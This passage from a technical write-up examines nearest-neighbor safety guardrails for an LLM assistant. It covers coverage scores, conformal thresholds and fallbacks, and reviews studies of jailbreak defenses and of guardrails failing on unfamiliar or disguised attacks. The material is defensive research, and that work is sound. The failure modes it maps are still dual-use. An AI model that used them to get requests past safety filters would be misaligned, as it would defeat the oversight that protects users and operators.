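On hallucinations, the embedding branch stayed near chance at every length, with AUROCs between about 0.46 and 0.56. It scored only 0.513 to 0.523 even on short prompts that fit within the encoder's limit, so truncation can't be the reason. Using an encoder that reads the whole prompt made little difference, and neither did scoring each piece of the passage together with the question and answer.

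The problem is that the vectors mainly represent topic and wording, not whether an answer is supported. Suppose a passage says that a company was founded in 1912. The answers "1912" and "1921" produce two texts that are almost identical in topic and wording, so a sentence encoder places them close together, although only the first answer is supported. If supported and unsupported answers are equally common around every vector, however small the neighborhood, the correct score for each vector is 0.5. A larger store then brings the vote closer to 0.5 for every query, so the estimate becomes more accurate but still can't separate supported answers from unsupported ones.

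The activation branch can do better because the language model reads the passage and the answer together, after an instruction to classify them. With length-matched stores, adding the uninformative embedding branch lowered the activation branch's score on long prompts from 0.607 to 0.515. Ronchetti recommends turning the embedding branch off for this task.

An operator can recognize this failure in the plot of error against neighbor distance. If error is still high for queries very close to stored examples, the system needs an encoder that separates the right answers from the wrong ones, not more examples of the same kind.

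### Trained guardrails have the same weakness

Methods other than retrieval can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but on only 33.8% of 145 new prompts written for the study. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

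Young suggests that some of the public prompts may have been in the guardrails' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests in a professional setting. A small gap doesn't prove that a guardrail is good. A model that refused everything would have scored 93% on the new prompts, because refusing was the right response to 135 of the 145. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

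Trained classifiers also have trouble with long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones. One of the new designs uses the highest token score instead of averaging over all tokens as earlier designs do, so a short harmful passage has more influence on the result. Window pooling in kNNGuard works similarly.

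Training directly on long prompts achieved similar results but raised the training cost more than tenfold. A retrieval system has an advantage, since Ronchetti's length-matched stores required only 100 more examples, but someone must first notice which kind of input the store lacks.

### Attack types absent from the store

Much of the evidence on kinds of input the store lacks comes from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety measures). *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, gave several defenses a few examples of six types of jailbreak. It then tested the defenses on new attacks of the same types and on variants they had not seen. One defense retrieved the five most similar examples and put them in the prompt of a language model that screened the input. Another fine-tuned the screening model.

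After one observed example of each type, fine-tuning cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on the same types and by 93.6% on unseen variants. The remaining fraction of the original success rate was about 16 times as large on the variants. The retrieval-based defense lost less protection on the variants than text-pattern filters or a classifier trained on embeddings, but fine-tuning did best. The test favored all the defenses, since the unseen variants were still closely related to known attacks. A language model had also expanded the observed examples into 1,000 imitations of each type, so the defenses had much more than one example to work with.

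Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, come closer to testing a type of input that the store lacks. They put examples of harmful requests, each with a safe response, into the prompts of three language models. Without any examples, one type of attack succeeded 53.4% of the time. A fixed set of general examples reduced this to 40.6%, and examples of a different type of attack reduced it to 42.5%. On one model, however, the general examples raised the success rate from 42.9% to 48.0%. When the researchers added 100 examples of the attack to a store of 50,000 ordinary harmful requests and retrieved the nearest ones, the success rate fell to 20.4%.

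For two of the three attack types, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the search to return the right type almost every time, even from the full store. The search was less accurate for the third type, which relied on translation. The store already contained some prompts in other languages, so this type was not entirely missing before the new examples were added.

The same defense worked against four older types of attack, although its initial store consisted of plain harmful requests. The attacks' average success rates fell from 30–45% to 3–16%. The store probably helped because it covered the topics of these requests, though not their form. An operator should therefore hold out topics and forms separately, then together, because a system may handle a familiar topic in a new form but fail when both are new.

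Retrieved neighbors can also mislead a model. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) describe a guardrail from Apple that gives a small language model the stored queries most similar to each new one. In one example, a harmless remark about disliking a color retrieves a racist sentence that shares most of its words. To measure the effect, they trained versions of the guardrail on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others.

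| Training | Average F1 | F1 on Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved examples | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| Retrieved examples | 0.563 | 0.471 |
| Retrieved examples, some deliberately misleading | 0.600 | 0.516 |

Retrieval alone barely improved performance on average and clearly reduced it on Dynahate, where 71% of the retrieved examples were misleading. Training with misleading examples prevented most of that loss and produced most of the average gain. It may also remedy Class-RAG's problem with irrelevant examples. But even the full Apple system, trained on more data, had F1 scores ranging from 0.650 to 0.998 on eight datasets it had not been trained on, so an average over such datasets is a poor guide to performance on a new one.

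Newer defenses still depend on having similar examples in the store. *SafetyMem*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, stores patterns from known jailbreaks and rules refined from past detection failures, so part of the defense improves only after an attack succeeds. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* retrieves both good and bad responses to help models refuse recent attacks on software agents. Whether either defense works on a type of attack missing from its store depends on what else the store contains. Holding out one type of attack from the store and testing on it would measure this directly.

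### Return the missing kind to the store

Once a hold-out test shows a weakness, the operator can return a few of the held-out examples to the store and repeat the test on the rest. Suppose the bank does this for two kinds of request.

| Examples returned | Error on inheritance questions | Error on requests about a spouse's account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% |
| 10 | 22% | 44% |
| 50 | 9% | 43% |

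The inheritance questions failed because the store had nothing like them, and collecting more examples solves the problem. The requests about a spouse's account hardly improve, probably because the encoder gives "my balance" and "my wife's balance" nearly the same vector. The bank needs a better encoder, a written rule or a human reviewer for these requests.

In Ronchetti's results, adding long examples helped the activation branch recognize harmful content in long prompts, but on long hallucination prompts it raised the embedding branch's score only from 0.479 to 0.489.

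The requests in the repeated test must not be near copies of those the bank has returned. Otherwise the error will fall for the same reason that a random split looks good, and the bank will conclude that ten examples cover a topic when they cover only requests like those ten.

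## Score how well each query is covered

Hold-out tests measure error for groups of past queries, but a running system has to judge each new query as it arrives. It needs a coverage score, which measures how well the stored examples cover that query. Many systems instead use vote agreement and treat a one-sided vote as a confident one, which works only if the retrieved examples are relevant to the query.

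### A one-sided vote can come from coin flips

Suppose a query's 13 nearest examples are unrelated to it, and each is equally likely to be labeled "allow" or "refuse". With equal weights, the refusal score is the number of "refuse" labels divided by 13. The score is within 0.1 of 0.5 only when 6 or 7 labels are "refuse", because 5/13 is 0.38 and 8/13 is 0.62. Of the 8,192 equally likely sets of labels, 3,432 meet that condition. In the other 58%, the vote looks decided even though it contains no information about the query.

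Real stores may do worse. Similar requests tend to share a label and be retrieved together, as the three "allow" requests were for the ransom note, so the vote on a distant query can easily be unanimous.

kNNGuard's rule for combining its two branches relies on vote agreement. If one branch's score is farther from 0.5 than the other's by more than 0.1, the other branch has no influence, however distant the winning branch's neighbors are.

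Suppose the activation branch finds relevant neighbors for a borderline prompt and scores it 0.55, while the embedding branch retrieves 13 unrelated prompts with about equal weights. The embedding branch outweighs the activation branch whenever at least nine of its labels agree, which happens 27% of the time by chance and reverses the decision in half of those cases.

An uninformative branch also lowered the combined score in Ronchetti's hallucination tests. A distance check might not have helped there, because the misleading neighbors could be very close to the query.

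A split vote doesn't imply poor coverage either. A query that lies 0.05 from seven "allow" examples and six "refuse" examples is well covered, and the split probably means that reviewers disagree about such requests. More examples would only confirm the disagreement, so someone has to clarify the policy. The ransom note instead needs relevant examples or a fallback. If a system records only the vote, its developers can't tell which remedy a query needs.

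### Five scores compared

The table applies five candidate scores to the bank's two queries. Higher values suggest better coverage for the trust score and the total kernel weight, and worse coverage for the other three.

| Score | Balance query | Ransom note |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest example | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Total kernel weight, bandwidth 1 | 1.8 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Distance relative to the neighbor's own spacing | 0.5 | 3.5 |
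| Gaussian-process variance, bandwidth 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Trust score | 8.1 | 1.7 |

**k-th neighbor distance.** This is the r in the error bound:

rₖ(q) = distance from q to its k-th nearest stored example.

The distance from a query to its k-th nearest stored example detects empty regions and needs no extra computation, because the search already produces it. With k = 1, a single stray example can make a region look covered, while k = 16 requires 16 examples nearby. The score doesn't use labels or account for how closely examples are spaced in each region. A distance of 0.3 may be normal among varied questions about inheritance but very unusual among balance questions that lie 0.02 apart.

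**Total kernel weight.** This is the denominator of the Nadaraya-Watson estimate:

W(q) = K(d₁/h) + … + K(dₙ/h).

The sum of kernel weights measures how much evidence is near the query. With a Gaussian kernel, 50 examples one bandwidth away from the query have a total weight of about 30, compared with 1 for a single exact match. The score depends heavily on the bandwidth h, and it counts near copies as if each added new evidence. The full sum includes every stored example, but with a narrow kernel the retrieved examples usually contribute most of the total.

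W can also help repair fusion rules like kNNGuard's. Adding the imaginary example from the earlier kernel estimate, with label 0.5 and weight λ, multiplies the score's distance from 0.5 by W/(W + λ). With λ = 0.1, the confidence of a unanimous vote falls from its normal 0.5 to 0.47 for the balance query, but almost to zero for the ransom note.

**Relative distance.** This score compares the query's neighbor distance with the spacing of the examples around it:

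u(q) = rₖ(q) / average of rₖ(x) over the k nearest stored examples x,

where rₖ(x) is the distance from x to its own k-th neighbor in the store. A value near 1 means that the query is about as close to its neighbors as they are to theirs. This detects a query just outside a dense cluster, which a single cutoff on distance could miss. But if the only two inheritance questions in the store are 3 units apart, a query 3 units from both has a score of 1 with k = 1, although its bias limit is 3·L. The operator has to compute one neighbor distance per stored example in advance and update some of them whenever the store changes.

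**Gaussian-process variance.** Let v be the list of kernel values between the query and the stored examples, and M the matrix of kernel values among the stored examples. Then

variance(q) = K(0) − vᵀ(M + σ²I)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix and σ² the label noise. Unlike the total kernel weight, this score discounts near copies. Suppose one stored example has a kernel value of 0.8 with the query, K(0) is 1 and σ² is 0.09. The variance is 1 − 0.64/1.09, or 0.41. Ten identical copies with independent labels lower it only to 0.37, while the total kernel weight rises from 0.8 to 8.

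The labels don't appear in the formula, so for a given kernel this score can't detect a sharp boundary or a disputed region. It also takes the most computation of the five. For a store of 40,000 examples, M has 1.6 billion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹³ operations. Using only the 16 retrieved examples reduces M to a 16 × 16 matrix. Leaving out examples can only raise the variance, so this shortcut never makes a query look better covered than the full calculation would.

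**Trust score.** Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed a score to check a classifier's decisions against a modified nearest-neighbor rule. Apart from a step that first removes isolated examples from each class, it is

trust(q) = distance to the nearest example of any other class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class.

High trust scores identified correct decisions with high precision, and low scores identified wrong ones, more reliably than the classifier's own confidence. Jiang and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that when a decision's trust score is high, the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate.

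The trust score detects queries near a boundary between classes, but because it is a ratio, it discards absolute distance. A query 0.10 from the nearest "allow" example and 0.17 from the nearest "refuse" example has about the same score as the ransom note, which is 10.0 and 16.6 from them. Very far from the store, the ratio approaches 1 whatever the labels are. The score needs one search per class and is most useful alongside a measure of distance.

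### Deep nearest-neighbor detection

Many of these ideas come from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing inputs from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied the simplest score to neural networks. The method takes an image's vector from the network's second-to-last layer, scales it to length 1 and measures its distance to the k-th nearest training image. It flags the image if this distance exceeds a cutoff.

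The distance to the k-th nearest example, rₖ, indirectly measures density. If k of n examples lie within rₖ of the query, their density there is roughly k/(n·c·rₖ^d), where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) therefore describes the cutoff as dividing inputs at a density level. Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same score and compares each distance with the reference examples' own k-th neighbor distances. This turns the distance into a percentile, which is easier to interpret when the encoder changes.

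Recent tests give mixed results. Balachandran (*Decodable but Not Detectable*, 2026) fine-tuned models to classify documents with one type left out, then tested whether neighbor distance could be used to detect that type. AUROC was 0.85 to 0.92 for memos, résumés, forms and scientific documents.

An earlier version of the memo test gave an AUROC of only 0.634. The model had trained on memos, and the reference set also contained them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing memos from both raised the AUROC to 0.924. An operator who has fine-tuned an encoder therefore needs to remove a held-out kind of request from the encoder's training data as well as from the store.

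The method did much worse on one group of newsgroup posts, about Mac hardware. Every detector built without examples of the new group scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples of both kinds reached 0.88 using measurements of how switching off parts of the model changed its vectors. The model therefore contained useful information that the detectors couldn't pick out without examples of the new group.

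Results are even worse for the embeddings of language-model prompts. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from each prompt to a collection of ordinary, safe prompts. On six sets of toxic or hateful text, this distance separated harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84. On six sets of dangerous requests and jailbreaks, the AUROC ranged from 0.22 to 0.67. At 0.22, a harmful prompt was usually closer to the safe collection than a safe prompt was.

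### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues propose a more elaborate system, T3, that also stores only safe prompts. It models how typical prompts relate to their neighbors and flags any prompt that departs from that pattern, so it doesn't need examples of every possible attack.

T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three text encoders. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every stored prompt that reaches as far as that prompt's k-th nearest stored neighbor. It draws another ball around each query, reaching as far as the k-th nearest of the other queries in the same batch. With m stored prompts, it then computes four statistics:

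- **Precision** is 1 if the query lies inside at least one stored prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of stored prompts' balls that contain the query, divided by k·m.
- **Recall** is the share of stored prompts inside the query's ball.
- **Coverage**, in this narrower sense, is 1 if the query's ball contains at least one stored prompt, and 0 otherwise.

By symmetry, a safe query from the same distribution as the store is equally likely to have any rank in distance from a given stored prompt, so it falls inside that prompt's ball with probability k/m. It therefore lies in k balls on average, and its expected density is 1/m. Some ordinary queries may still lie in no ball, because hubs take up many of the nearest-neighbor places.

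The four statistics from three encoders give 12 numbers per query. Using only safe prompts, T3 models these numbers with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around typical values. A query whose numbers fit the model poorly gets a high risk score. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with as few as 1,000 safe examples. In one timing test, checking a small language model's text every 20 words as it was generated added 1.5% to 6% to the running time.

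### What the 18 benchmarks measured

For most of the benchmarks, the store contained 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. The table shows results for the support vector machine version. The last column of the table gives the rate that Ganguly and colleagues call FPR@95.

| Harmful prompts | Plain neighbor distance, AUROC | T3, AUROC | T3, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
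| Six sets of toxic or hateful text | 0.77–0.84 | 0.96–0.99 | 2.0–18.6% |
| Five sets of policy violations, such as in code or personnel matters | – | 0.96–1.00 | 0.4–14.9% |
| AdvBench | 0.42 | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.67 | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.38 | 0.76 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.45 | 0.58 | 87.6% |
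| OR-Bench | – | 0.93 | 25.2% |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts that a system flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. Their numbers instead fit the share of harmful prompts that pass when the system accepts 95% of the safe ones. On OR-Bench, the Gaussian version of T3 has a rate of 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic test prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another test, with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but again no whole number of safe prompts.

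This changes the meaning of the paper's main claim, that T3 reduces false alarms by up to 40 times. If the reverse definition is right, every system in the comparison raised false alarms on 5% of safe prompts, and T3 let fewer harmful prompts through. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, T3 missed 2.0%. The paper compares this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a trained guardrail, but its results also include a stronger competitor, Google's Perspective API, at 51.7%. On Civil Comments, Perspective did slightly better, missing 14.1% to T3's 17.2%.

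Even the 5% applies only to safe prompts like those in the store. OR-Bench is the most relevant test of false alarms because it contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. But for that test, Ganguly and colleagues built the store from 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept such requests when given examples, but not how many it would flag with its ordinary store.

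Recall and coverage also depend on which other queries arrive in the batch. Hundreds of hateful tweets in one batch may lie close together, so their balls are small and contain few safe prompts. One hateful message among ordinary bank requests could have a much larger ball with many safe prompts inside. T3 might therefore do worse on live traffic than on benchmarks. In an experiment on four datasets, FPR@95 was 0.1% to 1.6% with all four statistics, and 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch.

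The choice of encoder also matters. On the six toxicity sets, the two versions of T3 had rates of 2% to 21% with the three standard encoders and 13% to 46% in tests with much larger ones.

### Transfer across languages

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, a detector built only from safe English text, also works in other languages. On the toxic prompts of RTP-LX, its support vector machine version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages, while PolyGuard, a trained guardrail, ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. On a second benchmark with nine languages, T3's Gaussian version stayed between 0.947 and 0.960.

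These scores compare harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts from one general collection, and the paper describes no separate safe prompts for each language. A detector that flagged everything in German would separate harmful German prompts from safe English ones very well. T3's good result on English shows that it detects more than a change of language, but a bank with German customers would still need to test it on ordinary German requests.

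### Unusual does not mean unsafe

T3 assumes that harmful requests are unusual. The benchmark evidence for this is strongest where the harmful text also differs from the store in style, as hateful tweets differ from instructions to an assistant. T3's AUROC is much lower on BeaverTails (0.61) and XSTest (0.58).

Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred from rejected responses in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Every method they tested did about as well as guessing. Paired responses often differed by only a few words, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and even the preferred ones contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen safe store. Their main text describes the main store as free of toxic examples, but their appendix lists hh-rlhf among its sources.

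A more encouraging test used HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 separated 46 such attacks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The disguise may have a recognizable style, so this small test doesn't show that T3 would detect harmful questions worded the way a customer normally would.

Safe requests can also be unusual, and they usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 daily requests are harmful, and a detector catches 83 of them while flagging 5% of the safe ones. It flags 495 safe requests, so only about one flagged request in seven is harmful. Refusing every flagged request would turn away many customers with rare but legitimate problems, such as questions about a dead relative's account.

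A store with both safe and harmful examples lets the system distinguish a request close to known harmful examples, which it can refuse on good evidence, from one far from both classes, which is uncovered. A store of only safe prompts gives both requests a high risk score.

### Distance measures unfamiliarity, not error

The main objection to all distance-based scores is that they measure how unusual an input looks to a particular model, not whether it comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats' because the classifier had never needed to tell the two apart. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC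 of only 0.537.

Even if an encoder captures the relevant difference, other features can hide it. Li and colleagues tested four models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found that measuring distance along only the most useful directions raised average AUROC by more than 10 percentage points. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse on others. Using larger models reduced the problem slowly. On a difficult test, a linear classifier given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't fully separate their vectors, even when the vectors came from a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

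A query's unfamiliarity is also different from its chance of getting a wrong answer, which matters more to an operator. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes.

The bank could encounter both kinds of error. Suppose its encoder places "What is my wife's account balance?" at (6.1, 1), only 0.1 from "What is my account balance?" The three nearest examples are all labeled "allow", and the neighbor distance suggests excellent coverage, but the right answer is "refuse". Suppose the encoder also handles Spanish badly and places a customer's question about her own balance at (15, 1). The nearest example is 7.6 away, but its label, "allow", happens to be right.

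The bank's earlier hold-out results show how common such errors might be. If we weight them by traffic, 30% of all wrong answers are on requests less than 0.2 from a stored example. Flagging every request beyond 0.6 would catch only 25% of the wrong answers, and 62% of the flagged requests would have received the right answer. If we treat requests in the same distance band as ties, distance predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.75, which is useful but well short of reliable.

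### What distance can still do

One reply is that a coverage score has a more modest purpose than either task, which is to measure how well the stored labels support an answer. The Spanish request got the right answer by luck. If she had asked about someone else's account and the encoder had placed that question nearby, the nearest examples would have been the same. It is therefore reasonable to flag the request even though the answer was right.

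This reply doesn't help with the request that is close to a stored example but needs the opposite answer, because a score based only on distance can't detect a sharp boundary.

Li and colleagues also examine several proposed fixes, including adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice. Similarly, a bank that stores cooking questions under the label "unrelated" would gain little protection against ransom notes.

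Their criticism of model uncertainty applies less directly to the Gaussian-process score. In their experiment, a linear classifier became more certain as its training set grew, and its uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, adding examples in one region leaves the variance high in distant regions. The score still misses any differences between queries that the encoder fails to represent.

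Distance and vote agreement can also complement each other. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, since a deployed system receives both. The bank can do this by grouping its 1,000 held-out requests by both distance and vote agreement. Suppose it counts a vote as one-sided when at least 80% of the neighbors agree.

| Distance to nearest example | Vote | Requests | Wrong answers | Error |
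|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | One-sided | 620 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Below 0.4 | Split | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |
| Above 0.4 | One-sided | 220 | 44 | 20% |
| Above 0.4 | Split | 80 | 24 | 30% |

In this example, a one-sided vote is reliable only when the neighbors are close. Grouping requests by agreement alone would combine the first and third rows, giving an error rate of 6.3% and hiding the much higher rate among distant requests. The nine wrong answers in the first row are worth reading individually, because neither score indicated a problem with them.

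## Set the threshold and choose the fallback

A coverage score affects a system's behavior only once the operator sets a cutoff beyond which the system won't act on the retrieved examples. He et al. tuned their robot's cutoff by hand. Conformal anomaly detection instead sets the cutoff from a sample of covered queries, so the operator can choose the rate of false alarms in advance.

### Rank the query among covered ones

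The operator first collects n reference queries that the store covers but does not contain. Reviewers can pick them by reading each query next to its retrieved examples and keeping those where the examples settle the answer. Suppose a higher score means worse coverage, as it does for neighbor distance. The conformal p-value of a new query q is then

p(q) = (1 + number of reference queries that score at least as high as q) / (n + 1).

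The system flags q as uncovered if p(q) is at most a chosen limit α. With 999 reference queries and a limit of 1%, it flags q when at most nine of them score at least as high as q, because (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01.

This limits false alarms because, if q is covered and comes from the same source as the reference queries, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The system flags q only if its score ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only make a flag less likely.

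*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, provided that nobody used the reference queries to build it. In a retrieval system, this means keeping them out of the store, where each would have a neighbor distance of zero. The operator also has to recompute the reference queries' scores whenever the store or the encoder changes. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 reference queries, a 1% limit never flags anything.

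The 1% rate is an average over all the reference samples an operator might draw. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky sample can keep the actual rate above that average. With 999 reference queries, the actual rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. An operator who wants more certainty can flag a query only when at most four reference queries score as high, which keeps the actual rate at or below 1% for about 97% of samples.

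The guarantee does not limit how many uncovered queries the system misses, because the proof does not involve their scores. If the bank replaced its coverage score with a random number, the system would still flag 1% of covered queries, as guaranteed, but it would also catch only 1% of uncovered ones. The bank can estimate the share it catches by removing some kinds of input from the store and testing on them, but that estimate may not apply to other kinds.

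### Correct for a change in traffic

The proof also requires today's covered queries to resemble the reference queries. Under covariate shift they may not, and the false-alarm rate can then exceed the limit. A weighted p-value corrects for this. Let w(x) be the frequency of inputs like x among today's covered queries, divided by their frequency among the reference queries. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula, which for scores that rise as coverage worsens becomes

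p(q) = [w(q) + sum of w(xᵢ) over reference queries scoring at least as high as q] / [w(q) + w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)].

Suppose the bank's 999 reference queries include 900 short messages and 99 long ones, but half of today's covered queries are long. Each short reference query gets a weight of 0.555 and each long one a weight of 5.05, so the weights still add up to 999. A long query arrives, and only nine reference queries, all long, score at least as high. The ordinary p-value is 0.01, so the system would flag the query. The weighted p-value is (10 × 5.05)/(999 + 5.05), or about 0.05, so the system lets it through. This correction is right if long messages simply tend to have larger neighbor distances.

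The method fails where the reference sample's distribution has no mass, because calculating w(q) there requires dividing by zero. As w(q) grows, it dominates both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the p-value approaches 1 and the system never flags the query, however far it is from the store. In the bank's example, a weight above about 10.1 is enough to prevent a flag, because the p-value is above 1% even if the query scores higher than every reference query. An operator who uses weights should therefore send queries with very large weights straight to the fallback.

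The bank must also estimate the weights from covered queries only. If it used all of today's traffic, many questions about a new product would make such questions look normal, even though the store has no answers to them.

### Most flags are false

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 queries a day, and 0.5% of them are uncovered. The detector flags 80% of the uncovered queries and wrongly flags 1% of the covered ones.

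| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Covered | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |

Only 400 of the 1,395 flags, or 29%, are correct, because covered queries are much more common. If a person spends three minutes on each flag, review takes about 70 hours of work a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would cut the false flags to about 100, but the bank would also catch fewer uncovered queries. If the share caught fell to 60%, three quarters of the flags would be correct and the bank would miss 200 uncovered queries a day.

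An operator can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to directly limit the expected share of flags that are false. Given a limit α and m queries, the procedure sorts the queries' p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k·α/m, and flags the k queries with the smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the p-values depend on one another because they all use the same reference sample. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit on the expected share still holds. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with 1,000 reference cases and a limit of 20%, 18% of the flags were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

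The procedure needs a much larger reference sample when uncovered queries are rare. With 999 reference queries, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With a 10% limit on false flags, at least 1,000 of 100,000 queries would have to reach that value before the procedure could flag any. Even if all 500 of the bank's daily uncovered queries reached it, typically only about 100 covered ones would too, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. With 9,999 reference queries, it could start flagging once 100 queries reached the minimum of 0.0001.

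Weighted p-values need a different procedure because, as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains, they lack the kind of dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee relies on. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) restores control over false flags by computing an extra set of p-values for each query.

The operator also should not use Fisher's method, a common way to pool p-values, to test whether a day's traffic as a whole has shifted. The method assumes the p-values are independent, and these are not. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many queries as reference queries, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the bank's 100,000 queries and 999 reference queries, their formula gives a false alarm rate of more than 40%.

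### What each fallback costs and assumes

Each fallback for a flagged query relies on an assumption that may fail for the very queries that need the fallback.

| Fallback | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Legitimate users get no help | Doing nothing is safe |
| Ask for clarification | Another message, and some users give up | The user knows the missing fact and tells the truth |
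| Pass to a person | Staff time and a wait | Someone is available and knows the policy |
| Pass to a slower model | Computing time | The second model knows something that the store lacks |
| Use the base model's trained behavior | Very little | The model's training covers this kind of query |
| Apply written rules | Writing and updating the rules | The rules address the case clearly |

Refusal is the usual default, but it has a drawback even when it prevents harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes refusing users as a form of misalignment with their preferences, accepted for the sake of the company's values. In their legal-advice project, Feng and colleagues asked experts to judge five types of response, including options milder than refusal, such as giving a general answer without specific facts or asking a follow-up question. A bank could likewise explain how estates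 usually work without revealing anything about a dead customer's account.

A clarifying question helps most when one missing fact separates two familiar cases. Asking "Whose account is this?" may bring a query close enough to the stored examples to handle, but it won't stop a fraudster who lies. If the fallback is a slower model from the same family, it may repeat the first model's mistake.

### Compare the expected losses

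The system should fall back when the expected loss from acting exceeds the expected loss from falling back. The loss from falling back includes the fallback's own mistakes and any harm from delay.

Suppose the system gets 40% of uncovered queries and 5% of covered ones wrong. It would then get about 210 of the bank's 1,395 flagged queries wrong. Having a person handle every flag at $6 each would cost $8,370 a day, or about $40 per error avoided, assuming the person is always right. This is worthwhile if the average wrong answer costs more than $40. But the cost of a wrong answer varies widely between requests, so a single fallback for every flag is rarely the best choice.

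A customer writes, "My mother died last week and someone is using her card. Please block it." The example store has no requests about a dead customer's card, so the system flags the message. Suppose 90% of such requests are genuine. Refusing a genuine one leads to an average of $400 in further fraud, while waiting for a person to review it leads to $40. Blocking a card by mistake costs only $50, because the bank can easily unblock it.

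| Response | Cost if genuine | Cost if not genuine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the card | $0 | $50 | $5 |
| Pass to a person | $46 | $6 | $42 |
| Refuse | $400 | $0 | $360 |

Refusing is by far the worst choice, and the bank should block the card even though the store has no similar cases. The 90% is a guess for that reason, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Passing the request to a person is better than blocking only if fewer than about half of such requests are genuine, and refusing is better than blocking only if fewer than one in nine are.

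For the ransom note, by contrast, a wrong translation does more harm than a wrong refusal. Suppose translating it for a criminal causes $10,000 of harm on average, while refusing a legitimate user costs $5 because other translators are easy to find. Translating is then better only if more than 99.95% of such requests are legitimate. Both queries are far from the store, so the coverage score alone can't determine the right fallback.

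### When no precedent applies

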